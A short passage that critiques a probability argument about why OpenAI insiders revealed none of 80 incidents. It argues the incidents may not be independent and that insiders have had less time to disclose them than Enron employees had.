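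That calculation treats the 80 incidents as independent, but they may not be. If everyone at OpenAI thought the incidents were a normal part of testing, or that the company would sue anyone who mentioned them, that one shared belief could explain why insiders revealed none of the 80. Many of the incidents are also recent, so insiders have had only months to reveal them, while employees at companies like Enron had years. A fair count would allow insiders the same amount of time, or at least leave out the incidents that the company disclosed within days.
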